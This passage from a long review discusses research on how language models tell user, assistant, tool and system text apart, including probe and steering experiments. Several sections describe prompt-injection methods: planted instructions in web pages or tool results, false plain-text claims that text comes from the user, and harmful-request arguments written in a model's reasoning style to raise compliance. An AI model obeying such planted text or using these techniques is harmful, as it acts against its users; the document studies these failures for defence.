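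½ δ<sup>T</sup> F δ,

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the state. Doubling the difference should therefore make the divergence about four times as large, and the divergence of the assistant version relative to that between the other two should be about 1/R<sub>A</sub>². Across the 25 models, the ranking by this formula closely matched the ranking by measured divergence, with a correlation of 0.94.

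In the 12 models without a self-index, the assistant version typically differed from the other versions about half as much as those versions differed from each other (a median ratio of 0.46). The ratio was 1.3 in models that had a self-index but did not recognise their own messages, and 5.1 in models that had a self-index and did recognise them. A self-index can therefore be slight, and the large differences are mostly in the models that recognise their own messages.

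### Asking the model who wrote a message

Li and colleagues tested recognition by asking models "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offering three answers: you, the user or the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Even without reasoning first, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the other two types.

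| | Recognises its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has a self-index | 7 models | 6 models |
| Has no self-index | 0 models | 12 models |

If recognition had nothing to do with the self-index, the chance that all seven recognising models would fall among the 13 with an index is

C(13,7) / C(25,7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. This calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two gpt-oss models and two from the Qwen3.8 family, so the true chance is probably higher. The threshold for recognition is also low. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed by answering "you" for 17% of its assistant messages, compared with at most 5% of the others, so it disowned most of the messages tagged as its own.

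The pattern held in a more natural conversation, in which the user asks for a short description and the message comes as the reply. Five of the 17 models tested this way recognised their own messages, and all five had a self-index. Eight of the models without a self-index could reason before answering, but they still claimed at most 8% of their assistant messages as their own. Recognition didn't depend on general ability either, since it had almost no relation to scores on a test of graduate-level science questions.

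### Removing and installing the index

A correlation across models can't show that the index causes recognition, so Li and colleagues edited it. In each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. To remove the index, they ran the model on an assistant message but replaced its values along those directions with the values from the user version of the same text. To install it, they did the reverse. If x is the activation list they are editing, y is the corresponding list from the other version and B is the matrix of directions, the edit is

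x ← x + (yB − xB)B<sup>T</sup>,

which leaves everything outside the chosen directions unchanged.

They did this in six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The last three columns show how much of the original gap between assistant and user messages each edit closed. Figures over 100% mean the edit overshot.

| Model | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for user messages | Removal | Installation | Removal along random directions |
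|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

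Removal worked in every model, but installation worked less evenly, and in GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 21% of the gap even with 64 directions per layer. The results for MiMo and EXAONE are less convincing than their percentages look, because these models seldom said "you" even before the edits, and edits along random directions also had a considerable effect.

The researchers never edited the role header, so the word "assistant" was still in the context during removal, and the position where the model begins its answer could have drawn on it directly. Yet the models hardly ever answered "you". They seem to have answered from the copy of the role that the later tokens carried rather than from the header. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, edits at the tokens that close the message produced most of the effect, as did edits before the last third of the layers.

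An edit that damaged the model in general could also have stopped it from saying "you". Li and colleagues therefore asked the same models for the last number in the message, and separately for the product of two unrelated two-digit numbers. The models answered at least 93% of these questions correctly in every role and after every edit, so they could still read the message and do arithmetic.

### A game in which the source matters but nobody asks

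A direct question about authorship could trigger a process that the model doesn't normally use. To test this, Li and colleagues had the models play a number-guessing game that required them to know who had written a message, without asking them directly. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. One message said "I'm the setter for this game" or something similar. If this was in an assistant message, the model was the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it was in a user message, the model should guess a number.

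The researchers analysed edits only for models that could already play the game. MiMo and EXAONE could not, because they nearly always acted as the setter, even when the user had claimed that part. In those cases, they took the user's words as their own although the tags in their context were correct.

Each of the remaining models changed roles as predicted after at least one of the two edits, and no edit had the opposite effect. The size of the effect varied a lot. In all 100 games under one version of the rules, removal made gpt-oss-120b stop acting as the setter. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal didn't change any games under either version, although it had completely removed the model's recognition of its messages. That model must have had another way of telling whose "I" it was, perhaps by looking at the header itself or by carrying the role in directions that the edit did not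 touch.

### A mark of the assigned role

Li and colleagues wrote the texts themselves, so none of the assistant messages came from the model. When Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", its answer matched the assigned role but not the actual authorship. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the choice on the grounds that a deployed model's context is its only record of what it wrote. But the self-index would then mark an assistant turn invented by a developer as the model's own, and a reply the model did write would lose the mark if a user pasted it back in. Li and colleagues compare the index to corollary discharge, but that signal comes from producing something, while the index comes from a label in the input.

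A model that judged by authorship would also have failed their test, since it should correctly deny having written the note about a ledger. That probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because a neutral text gives few clues to who wrote it. But it means the test measures whether a model reads the tag, and provides little evidence of how well the model recognizes its own writing.

Li and colleagues also tested no tool messages, so their experiment leaves out the distinction that matters most for security, between text from the user and text from a tool. When a model obeys a stranger's "Please delete the old draft", it has usually mistaken text from a tool for a request from the user. A self-index separates the assistant's messages from everyone else's, but it doesn't necessarily separate the user's from a tool's.

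### An empty block in the template

Chat templates often add other formatting along with the role name. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message that contains no reasoning, to keep the format consistent with messages that do contain it. Because the block appears only in assistant messages, a model can use it as a sign of the role.

The template has an option that leaves this block out. When Li and colleagues used it with reasoning switched off, the probability that the model would claim its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the header still contained the word "assistant". The assistant version was now distinct from the user version at only nine of the 64 layers, all of them near the start. Adjusting the positions of the later tokens to match the user version made no difference, so the effect came from the block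 itself rather than from the shift in position it caused.

The dependence on extra formatting was weaker in other tests. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.8-27B still identified 63% of its messages as its own without the block. In gpt-oss, where the extra formatting is a tag for the "final" channel, hiding the tag from later tokens reduced the rate from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one. These models must have got much of their information from the role name.

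Still, all seven models that recognised their messages in the main experiment have templates that add some formatting only to assistant messages. Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds no such formatting, recognised its messages only in the more natural conversation. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B had a self-index without the extra formatting but did not recognise their messages.

This complicates Li and colleagues' suggested explanation for the index. They note that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, and conjecture that the index develops when training rewards a model for telling its own records from everything else, as work with tools might. But the older models' templates don't add the empty block, and in those models the assistant version stood apart at six and 13 layers, much as it did in Qwen3.8-27B without the block. The template may therefore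 account for much of the difference between the models, at least when they answer without reasoning. Training may still explain why Qwen3.8-27B can manage without the block when it reasons first, which neither older model could do.

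## The view that models go by how text sounds

Li and colleagues used neutral texts, so the wording never pointed to a different source from the tag. But much of the text in a real chat sounds as if it came from a particular source. "Please delete the old draft" sounds like a user even in a tool result. Ye and colleagues argue that when the wording and the tag conflict like this, the model goes by how the text sounds. They call this role confusion, meaning that a model represents or treats text as coming from a role other than the one its tags assign.

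### Separating the tag from the style

Their evidence comes from the role probes described earlier, which they trained on identical web text under all five tags because style and tag go together in ordinary chats. To see what would go wrong with chats, let s be how much a passage sounds like reasoning, and let g be 1 if it has a reasoning tag and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that in effect computes

score = a·s + b·g

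could do equally well on chats by using only the style (b = 0), only the tag (a = 0) or any mixture, because s and g rise and fall together. Nobody could then tell what a high score on a new passage meant.

When the web text is identical, s is the same under every tag, so only the term b·g can help the probe. The researchers also left out the tag tokens, so the probe had to learn from the tag's effect on the words in between.

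A high reasoning score on text that has no reasoning tag therefore needs an explanation. The likeliest is that style and tag change the activations in overlapping ways. In the simplest version, the model combines both in a single quantity,

m = α·s + β·g,

and the probe measures m. On neutral web text s is close to zero, so m varies only with the tag. On text that sounds strongly like reasoning, α·s can make m large without any tag.

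The probes have to divide 100% among five roles, with no option for "none of these", so a high score for some role isn't remarkable in itself. It matters more whether untagged text scores highly for the role whose style it has.

### One conversation, tagged three ways

Ye and colleagues tested this on a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The user asks two questions, and the model reasons before answering each one. They made three versions with the same wording. One had the correct role tags, one had no role tags, and one had the whole conversation inside a single user message. They ran each version through the model and scored every token at a middle layer.

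| Text in the style of | Score for | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| the user's questions | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| the model's answers | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

(An appendix gives 82% for reasoning without tags.) With correct tags, the questions scored 3% as reasoning and the answers 5%, so the probes worked on chats even though they were trained only on web text. The third version, with user tags, tests the tags' influence most directly. If the tags determined the scores, all the text should have scored close to 100% as user text, but the reasoning-style text scored 2% and the answers 1%. The user tag had some effect, raising the user score of the questions from 75% to 82%.

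Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has one internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. When the two conflict, style has the stronger effect. In a footnote, they claim more cautiously that the two are the same up to overlapping linear projections. Two passages can be similar along the direction that a probe measures and still differ along many others. A new probe, trained on reasoning-style text under different tags, might still recover the tag. In Li and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b usually claimed neutral messages as its own when they had an assistant tag, so information about the tag does reach the later layers. Both results make sense if the tag has a modest effect that is visible when the text is neutral but outweighed by a strong style.

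"Style" here also covers more than wording. Charles Ye (charlescye on forums) confirmed that the researchers ran each version as a complete conversation, so every passage had its usual text before and after it. A model might treat a passage as reasoning partly because it comes between a question and an answer.

The choice of model matters too. Ye and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate user text from assistant text well in every model they tried, but reasoning was less often separable. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good in this respect.

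### User-style text with a tool tag

To check the result on more text, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections and ran them through four open-weight models. They kept the human messages but had each model write its own replies, so the replies were in the model's natural style. They then compared the correctly tagged conversations with versions placed entirely inside a tool result.

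| Model | User-style text: user score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags | Assistant-style text: assistant score, correct tags | Assistant score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

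Changing the tag from user to tool lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the model had relied on the tags, the score would have fallen to almost zero. Style had more influence than the tag from the early layers onwards.

These figures probably overstate the confusion in ordinary use, because the tool result contained only chat. In a separate set of 100 tests, Ye and colleagues scored requests embedded in real web pages, which averaged 51% as user text and 32.5% as tool output. The model still represented the requests more as the user's words than as part of the page, but by a much smaller margin, possibly because a few sentences inside an encyclopedia article are surrounded by many cues that suggest a web page.

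All four models have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Ye and colleagues chose models with public weights because nobody outside the company can read the activations of a closed model. They leave larger models to future work.

### Plain-text declarations

A text can also come with a claim about its source. Ye and colleagues placed the same instruction in web pages and varied only the framing around it, using 212 versions. Some attributed the instruction to the user in plain text, some attributed it to another role, and 30 indicated no role. The probe scored only the words of the instruction, so any difference in the score had to come from the framing.

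Framings that declared that the instruction came from the user made up 24% of all framings but 100% of the top 5% by user score. Framings that presented the instruction as tool data tended to have low user scores. So a declaration, true or false, can move the model's representation in either direction.

This is less surprising given how attention works, since the declaration is right next to the instruction, while the real tool header may be much earlier in the text. Outsiders can't write the real header, but that doesn't affect how much weight the model gives it.

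In a forum comment posted as charlescye, Ye guesses that models largely inherit their behaviour around roles from pre-training. He suspects that if a base model has already learned cues to who is speaking, later training will not easily override them. He offers no experiment to support this.

The effect of declarations also shows that the view that models go by how text sounds is too narrow. The instruction sounded the same in every framing, but the declaration changed, and it influenced the model even though anyone could have written it.

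### Position and the system role

Position seems to be the most important cue for the system role. Earlier researchers had noticed that system messages lose priority as they get longer, and that swapping text between the system and user roles often leaves a model's output unchanged. Ye and colleagues suspected that models recognise system text by its place at the start of the context.

One experiment removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, 100 tokens into the sequence. The untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system message scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. If the tag determined the model's representation, the score should have jumped at that message.

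The probes could not have learned this link between position and role from their own training, because every passage appeared in the same positions under each of the five tags. The model must have learned it, which fits earlier evidence that role training can teach models to use position as a shortcut for role. System messages come first in nearly every chat, so being first predicts the system role almost as well as the tag does.

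It is less clear that this explains why long system messages lose priority. The model has probably hardly ever seen a system message in the middle of shuffled chat, and it may handle one there differently from one in the normal place. Ye and colleagues also put the message at the start, and the system score fell quickly with position. But the text after the message was not system text, so the score would fall there even if the model read its tags correctly. A better test would measure the score throughout one long system message in its usual place. The experiment also used only gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers note that training on system prompts differs a lot between models.

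### A replication that could not settle the cause

These results all concern what probes can find in a model's activations. Ye and colleagues link them to behaviour, finding that models follow planted instructions more often when the probes more strongly identify those instructions as coming from a trusted role. They call role confusion a causal driver of this compliance, but this is disputed.

Mogford, who tests the security of AI systems professionally, described a replication in a forum post. He used gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card, and his main results went in the same direction as the paper's. But he pointed out that two causal accounts fit them:

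style → role confusion → compliance

role confusion ← style → something else → compliance

In the second account, the style of a text affects the role score and the model's behaviour separately. The score would then be correlated with the behaviour without causing it.

To decide between the accounts, Mogford tried to change the model's role representation without changing the text. He used 16 harmful requests, each with a planted passage in two versions that made the same argument, only one of which sounded like the model's reasoning. He first tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but hardly changed compliance. With the score at about 0.93 for both versions, the model complied in 75% of cases with the reasoning-style version and 25% of cases with the other.

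This looked like good evidence for the thermometer until he checked whether his method could affect compliance at all. He computed the difference between the model's activations when it had complied and when it had refused, and steered along that difference. Pushing the refused cases towards compliance lowered the compliance rate from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it. Pushing the complied cases towards refusal lowered the rate only from 75% to 62%. Since even a direction built to change compliance had so little effect, the failure of the reasoning direction was not evidence for the thermometer, and he withdrew his conclusion.

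He then tried patching, which replaces activations instead of adding to them. At three layers, he replaced the activations of the reasoning-style passage with those of the other version, and compliance fell from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered compliance just as much. Replacing only the part that the role probe uses was too small a change to have an effect, and amplifying that part had no more effect than amplifying a random part equally. Patching apparently lowered compliance by disturbing the model, regardless of the content of the change.

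The experiment was also small. A rate of 25% among 16 requests is 4 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 52%. With so few requests, the experiment could have missed it if the role-related patch had a considerably larger effect than the random one. Another researcher replicating the paper replied that steering can also give misleading results if it is too weak or if the data for it are badly chosen.

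Mogford still leaned towards the thermometer because about 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the probe's role directions, and because the reasoning score no longer predicted compliance among passages of the same style. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, since rewording a passage changes much besides its apparent source, and most of the difference should therefore lie elsewhere. If the figure is a share of squared length, as such figures usually are, a few random directions out of this model's 2,880 would account for well under 1% of the difference, so 5% is a lot. Still, the other 95% suggests that a model has plenty of information that could distinguish "sounds like reasoning" from "has a reasoning tag", even if the role probe gives both the same score.

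### The reply from economics

Ye, posting as charlescye, replied under Mogford's post and conceded a good deal. He thinks the probe directions are downstream measurements of the model's real role feature, so steering along them need not change anything. Some of his team's own steering results had looked promising but turned out not to be robust. But he wrote that the paper's claim is that role confusion causes compliance, which could be true even if nobody has found the direction that controls it.

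He compared the argument to the method of instrumental variables, which economists use when they can't manipulate a cause directly. Suppose they want to know whether attending a course helps students pass an exam. Keen students are more likely both to attend and to pass, so comparing attenders with non-attenders would mislead. The economists can instead send invitations to a random half of the students. If Z is the invitation, X attendance and Y passing, the effect of X on Y is

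(average Y with Z − average Y without Z) / (average X with Z − average X without Z).

If the invitations raise attendance by 50 percentage points and the pass rate by 10, attending raises the chance of passing by 20 points for the students whom the invitation persuaded. This assumes that an invitation affects exam results only by getting students to attend. If the letter also contained study tips, the estimate would be wrong.

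The experiment with declarations varies the framing of an instruction, keeps the instruction the same, and compares role confusion, measured by the user score, with compliance. Ye argues that if the two rise together, then confusion causes compliance, compliance causes confusion, or a third factor causes both. Compliance can't be the cause, because the researchers measure the score before the model writes anything. A third factor would have to vary with real role tags when the content is fixed, respond to false declarations and influence compliance. Ye says that anything fitting this description is either role identity or a component of it.

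This makes a single hidden cause unlikely, but a framing might raise the user score through one change in the activations and compliance through another, as a letter with study tips would do. For example, a declaration sets the instruction apart from the rest of the page, which could make the model more likely to act on it regardless of who seems to have written it. Only the change that affects the score would then have to vary with real role tags. So the argument doesn't rule out the framing itself as a common cause.

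Allowing for "a component" of role identity also weakens the conclusion. A user tag marks both who is speaking and that the text has the authority to give instructions. The probes learned whatever the tag changes, so a high user score may reflect either. If a declaration leads the model to treat an instruction as binding without representing the user as its source, the score and compliance would both rise. On Ye's terms this would still be role confusion, but the model's mistake would be about authority, not about where the words came from.

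Among framings in the paper that declared the same role, those with higher user scores still led to more compliance. This result helps Ye because it shows that the declared role alone doesn't account for the link. Ye accepts that confounds are harder to exclude in the experiment on reasoning style, because rewording a passage changes many things at once. He thinks the score failed to predict compliance within one style because the scores there varied too little for a correlation to show.

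### Steering between "tool" and "user"

A later forum post reports a steering experiment that did change behaviour. The experimenters asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction. The instruction was labelled as coming from the user in one version of the page and from a tool in the other. At layer 11, they averaged the activations of the instruction's words in each version, then subtracted the tool average from the user average to get a direction from "tool" to "user". They added this direction to the activations at varying strengths.

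With an addition less than half as large as the activations, a role probe at layer 14 scored the instruction as almost 100% user or 100% tool, depending on the steering direction. Steering towards "user" raised compliance step by step from nearly zero to nearly 80%, and steering towards "tool" lowered it to nearly zero. The experimenters ran 50 trials at each strength, plus 20 with a random direction as a control. With 50 trials, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

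This is better evidence for a causal role than anything in Mogford's replication, because the instruction stayed the same and steering increased compliance as well as reducing it. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from following a complicated instruction, as Mogford found, but damage is unlikely to make it follow one it would otherwise ignore.

The choice of direction may explain part of the difference. A probe's weights serve to tell roles apart, and the best direction for this is often not the one along which the roles differ most. If the activations for two roles have averages μ<sub>user</sub> and μ<sub>tool</sub> and the same pattern of variation Σ, the best linear separator points along

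Σ<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>user</sub> − μ<sub>tool</sub>),

whereas the experimenters added μ<sub>user</sub> − μ<sub>tool</sub> itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mogford's compliance direction was also a difference between two sets of activations and had little effect. The kind of text may matter too. According to a comment on the post, five people had told the paper's team that steering didn't work, and all of them had tested only reasoning-style text. The new experiment did not test reasoning either.

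The result also does not answer the objection about authority. The experimenters built their direction from two declarations, so it contains every difference between them, including any in how binding the instruction seems. They could test this by removing the part of the direction that the role probe measures and steering with the rest. If compliance still rose, something other than the measured role would be causing the increase.

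### Role scores in two newer models

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI applied role probes to two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They compared 2,000 texts containing planted instructions with 1,000 harmless ones, using the system score where Ye and colleagues had used the user and reasoning scores. They measured the probability that a random text with planted instructions scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

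In the Qwen model, this probability was 0.822 for planted instructions that the model followed and 0.631 for those it didn't. In the Gemma model, the figures were 0.802 and 0.757. In both models, the instructions that were followed looked more like system text than those that weren't, though the difference was slight in Gemma.

This extends the correlation to two more model families, but it isn't a strict replication. The planted text was always inside a user message, under a heading that identified it as external content, so there was no tool tag for the model to override. The successful and unsuccessful texts also differed in wording, which makes a common cause harder to rule out than in Ye and colleagues' experiment with one fixed instruction. Gupta and Tembey separated successful from unsuccessful instructions more clearly by measuring how far the model's attention shifted away from the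 user's task than by measuring which role the text resembled. The attention score was 0.949 for successful instructions and 0.691 for unsuccessful ones in Qwen, and 0.887 and 0.636 in Gemma.

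## Which wins when tag and style conflict

The experiments behind these two views are compatible because they used different kinds of text. Li and colleagues varied the tag on neutral text and found that it affected many models' representations of a message and some of those models' answers about it. Ye and colleagues paired the tag with text in a strong, conflicting style and found that the style had more influence. Both results make sense if a model adds up the evidence from the tag and the wording. Even a weak tag effect would then decide the outcome on neutral text, but a strong style could outweigh it.

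### One model in both experiments

gpt-oss-20b allows the closest comparison because both teams studied it.

| | Neutral text | Styled text |
|---|---|---|
| Material | short descriptions with no "I", "you" or instruction | real chats, with replies by the model itself |
| Tags compared | assistant, user, system | the correct tags, or one tool tag around everything |
| Measure | the model's answer, after reasoning, about who wrote the message | a role probe's score for the words of the message |
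| Result | "you" for 77% of assistant messages and 0% of user messages | with a tool tag, user-style text scored 87.6% user and 9.3% tool |

Another difference is that the probe scored only the words of a message, not the tag tokens around them. When Li and colleagues edited activations, the edits that most affected the model's answer were at the tokens that close the message. So a user's question inside a tool result could score as user text at every word while the closing marker still carries the information that a tool supplied it. Neither team asked gpt-oss-20b who wrote a message whose style and tag conflicted, so their results leave this possibility open.

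### Adding up tag and content

Log-odds are a convenient scale for adding evidence. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so 0 means that both are equally likely, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If a text could come from the user or a tool, a simple model is

log [P(user) / P(tool)] = c + t with a user tag, and c − t with a tool tag.

The content term c is positive if the text sounds more like a user, and the tag term t is how far the tag shifts the result in either direction. The tag decides the outcome if t is larger than the absolute value of c. On neutral text, c is close to zero, so even a small t is enough.

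Ye and colleagues published the averages needed to work this out. In gpt-oss-120b, user-style text scored 88.2% user and 3.8% tool with user tags, and 85.2% user and 10.1% tool with tool tags. So

c + t = log (88.2 / 3.8) ≈ 3.1

c − t = log (85.2 / 10.1) ≈ 2.1,

which gives a content term of about 2.6 and a tag term of about 0.5. The content favours "user" about five times as strongly as the tag favours either role. The same calculation for the other models gives:

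| Model | Log-odds, user tags | Log-odds, tool tags | Content term | Tag term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | at least 7.6 | 2.2 | at least 4.9 | at least 2.7 |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b are lower limits because its tool score with user tags rounds to 0.0%. Its tag term is the largest of the four, but its content term is even larger.

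The tag term also depends on which two roles are compared. For assistant-style text in gpt-oss-120b, the tag term calculated from the assistant and tool scores is at least 2.2, more than four times the value for user against tool. This fits the finding that gpt-oss-120b almost always recognises neutral messages with an assistant tag as its own. A model may be good at telling its own turns from other text but poor at telling a user from a tool.

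### What the averages can hide

The content term covers everything that favours one role regardless of the tag, including style, the surrounding chat and any general tendency of the probe to answer "user". If that tendency contributed 1.0 in gpt-oss-120b, the content of the text would contribute only 1.6. Each model's figures also come from a single probe, and another probe might give the tag more weight.

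Averaging is also a problem because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. An average of 85.2% user and 10.1% tool could mean that nearly every word scored about 85% user, or that most words scored almost 100% user and about a tenth scored almost 100% tool. In the second case, the tag would have completely determined the role of some words and had no effect on others, so a tag term of 0.5 would describe none of them.

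On neutral text, where c is zero, the simple model with t at 0.5 gives the tagged role a probability of only 62%. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was highly accurate on neutral text it had not seen, and such a probe would normally be more confident than that. The tag therefore probably has a larger effect on neutral text than on chats. If so, a strong style reduces the tag's effect as well as outweighing it.

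### Taking a style apart

Ye and colleagues also removed stylistic features one at a time from passages that imitated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. The passages appeared in user messages, and a second model rewrote each one, changing one feature but keeping the argument. The table also shows how much each change reduced the log-odds of "reasoning" against all other roles.

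| Change to the passage | Reasoning score | Fall in log-odds | Model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79% | | 61% |
| replacing "The user" | 65% | 0.71 | 42% |
| replacing the five most typical word pairs | 60% | 0.92 | 42% |
| replacing "we" and "us" | 75% | 0.23 | 58% |
| turning clipped fragments into ordinary sentences | 42% | 1.65 | 26% |
| rewriting the whole style | 20% | 2.71 | 10% |

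The drops for word pairs, pronouns and sentence structure add up to 2.80, close to the 2.71 drop for rewriting the whole style. We would expect this if the model adds up cues within a style, though a match between a few averages could be a coincidence.

In the models that recognise their own messages, Li and colleagues found that changing one ordinary word before a text affected next-token predictions only 8% as much as changing the tag from user to assistant (the median across models). A style can still outweigh a tag, perhaps because it consists of many words and constructions that all suggest the same source.

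### Why training may not correct this

In ordinary chat data, tag and style almost always agree. Suppose they agree in 999 of every 1,000 training messages. A model that relies only on style will get the source wrong once in 1,000 messages, so training will rarely correct it.

Developers usually train a chat model to predict its own turns but not the user's words, so training penalises a mistake about an earlier message only if it makes the model's reply worse. If the model takes a quotation for the user's own words and still gives a good answer, training doesn't teach it to read the tag next time.

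The tag term corresponds to a belief about how reliable the tag is. A reader who has only the tag to go by, and believes it is right with probability p, should give it a weight of log [p / (1 − p)], so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a p of 62%. Tags in training data are right nearly all the time, so an ideal reader would give them far more weight. But training won't correct a model that gives them too little weight as long as the style leads to the same answer.

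Models learn accidental regularities of this kind. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Ye and colleagues found that the token without a space strongly raises the reasoning score on its own, while the token with a space does not.

This argument explains why models would keep relying on style, but not why they start. A model that relied only on the tag would do equally well on the same data. Ye suspects that models start with style because they learn it in pre-training, before they have seen any role tags. Later training on conflicting instructions may not correct this, because a model can succeed in that training by recognising what attacks look like.

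### How people differ

People also rely on what a source would probably say, but in Bayen and colleagues' account they do so only when they don't remember the source. A chat model always has the tag in its context unless software has cut it. If the chat model worked the way people do in that account, it would use the tag and ignore the style. In the additive model, the style counts even when the tag is there.

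The averages for gpt-oss-120b would also fit a model that sometimes reads the tag and otherwise guesses from the style. Counting only the user and tool scores, user-style text scored 95.9% user with user tags and 89.4% with tool tags. Such a model would produce both figures if it used the tag 6.5% of the time and otherwise answered "user" 95.6% of the time. But on neutral text, it would have to guess at random between the two roles whenever it didn't use the tag, so it would be right just 53% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the probes. The additive model at least favours the correct role on neutral text.

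### Conflicts between instructions

Other experiments give a model two instructions it can't both follow and record which one it obeys. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting requirements. The system message might require at least 10 sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. They also swapped the two requirements, which made 1,200 prompts in total, and wrote a longer version of each prompt.

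When given a single requirement, the six models, all released in 2024, followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system and user messages conflicted, they followed only the system message in 10% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. When both conflicting requirements were in the user message, all six followed the one for lowercase more often than the one for capitals, and the one for at least 10 sentences more often than the one for fewer than five.

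These results don't show that the models mistook one role for another. They may have correctly identified which instruction came from the system message and still followed the other one. Style can't easily explain the failures either, because an instruction like "Your response should contain at least 10 sentences" could come from a developer or a user. The system message was also in its usual place at the start, so its position matched its tag.

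Labels in plain text worked better than the role tags. Geng and colleagues marked the requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the models to follow the first one in a conflict. With this guidance in the user message, obedience rose to between 52% and 81%. The models could evidently rank instructions when the ranking was in words. They may have failed to read the role tags, or read them without treating them as a ranking. However, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the hierarchy brought little benefit in an earlier benchmark, IHEval.

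*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) measured how much each of two conflicting requirements contributed to the first word of the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that usually obeyed the user. In some prompts, the system message conflicted with the user message. In others, both requirements were in the user message, and one supposedly had the support of most professionals. The system's requirement contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's requirement contributed at least as much as the competing one in 71%. Yet the two requirements pushed the first word in opposite directions more often in the system-user conflicts (25.6% compared with 16.4%). So the model seems to have detected many of these conflicts without resolving them in favour of the system message.

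A linear probe on the model's activations could also predict which requirement the answer would follow. This prediction doesn't require information about whose requirement it was, since a model that ignored every tag and preferred long answers would also choose predictably.

Ye and colleagues tested the link to role perception more directly, using 160 prompts based on Geng and colleagues' conflicts. They used the ratio of system score to user score in gpt-oss-20b to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. Given one prompt where it did override and one where it didn't, the ratio ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the number of tokens. Misperceived roles may therefore explain some of the disobedience, but the ratio leaves many cases unexplained.

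Newer tests find large differences between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system message, those that favour the user message, and those for which the role makes no difference. In the Gemma-4 family, the system role had more effect in larger models. A model that consistently favours the user message must be able to tell the two messages apart, even if only by which one came last, so its mistake is in how it ranks them.

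In the same paper, steering Llama-3.1-8B raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, so the model could follow that message more often than it normally did. But the steering covered only four of the benchmark's 41 conflicts, and the directions that best separated the two outcomes did not give comparable control.

Across the models in *IH-Benchmark* (2026), compliance averaged 84.6% when the system message conflicted with the user and 69.6% when the user conflicted with a tool. The first figure is much higher than Geng and colleagues' results, but the prompts and scoring differ, so the gap isn't a direct measure of progress. Several models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than at resisting planted instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. Both kinds of instruction came through a tool, so the tag can't explain the difference, and the models must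 also have responded to what the instructions asked for.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers would have to vary tag, style, topic and authorship independently to find out how much each contributes. Li and colleagues varied only the tag. In Ye and colleagues' larger comparison, each model wrote its own replies, so a high assistant score could come from the assistant style or from the model having written the text. Style and topic are also hard to separate. For example, the phrase "the user" is typical of how gpt-oss-20b reasons, but it also makes the sentence about the user.

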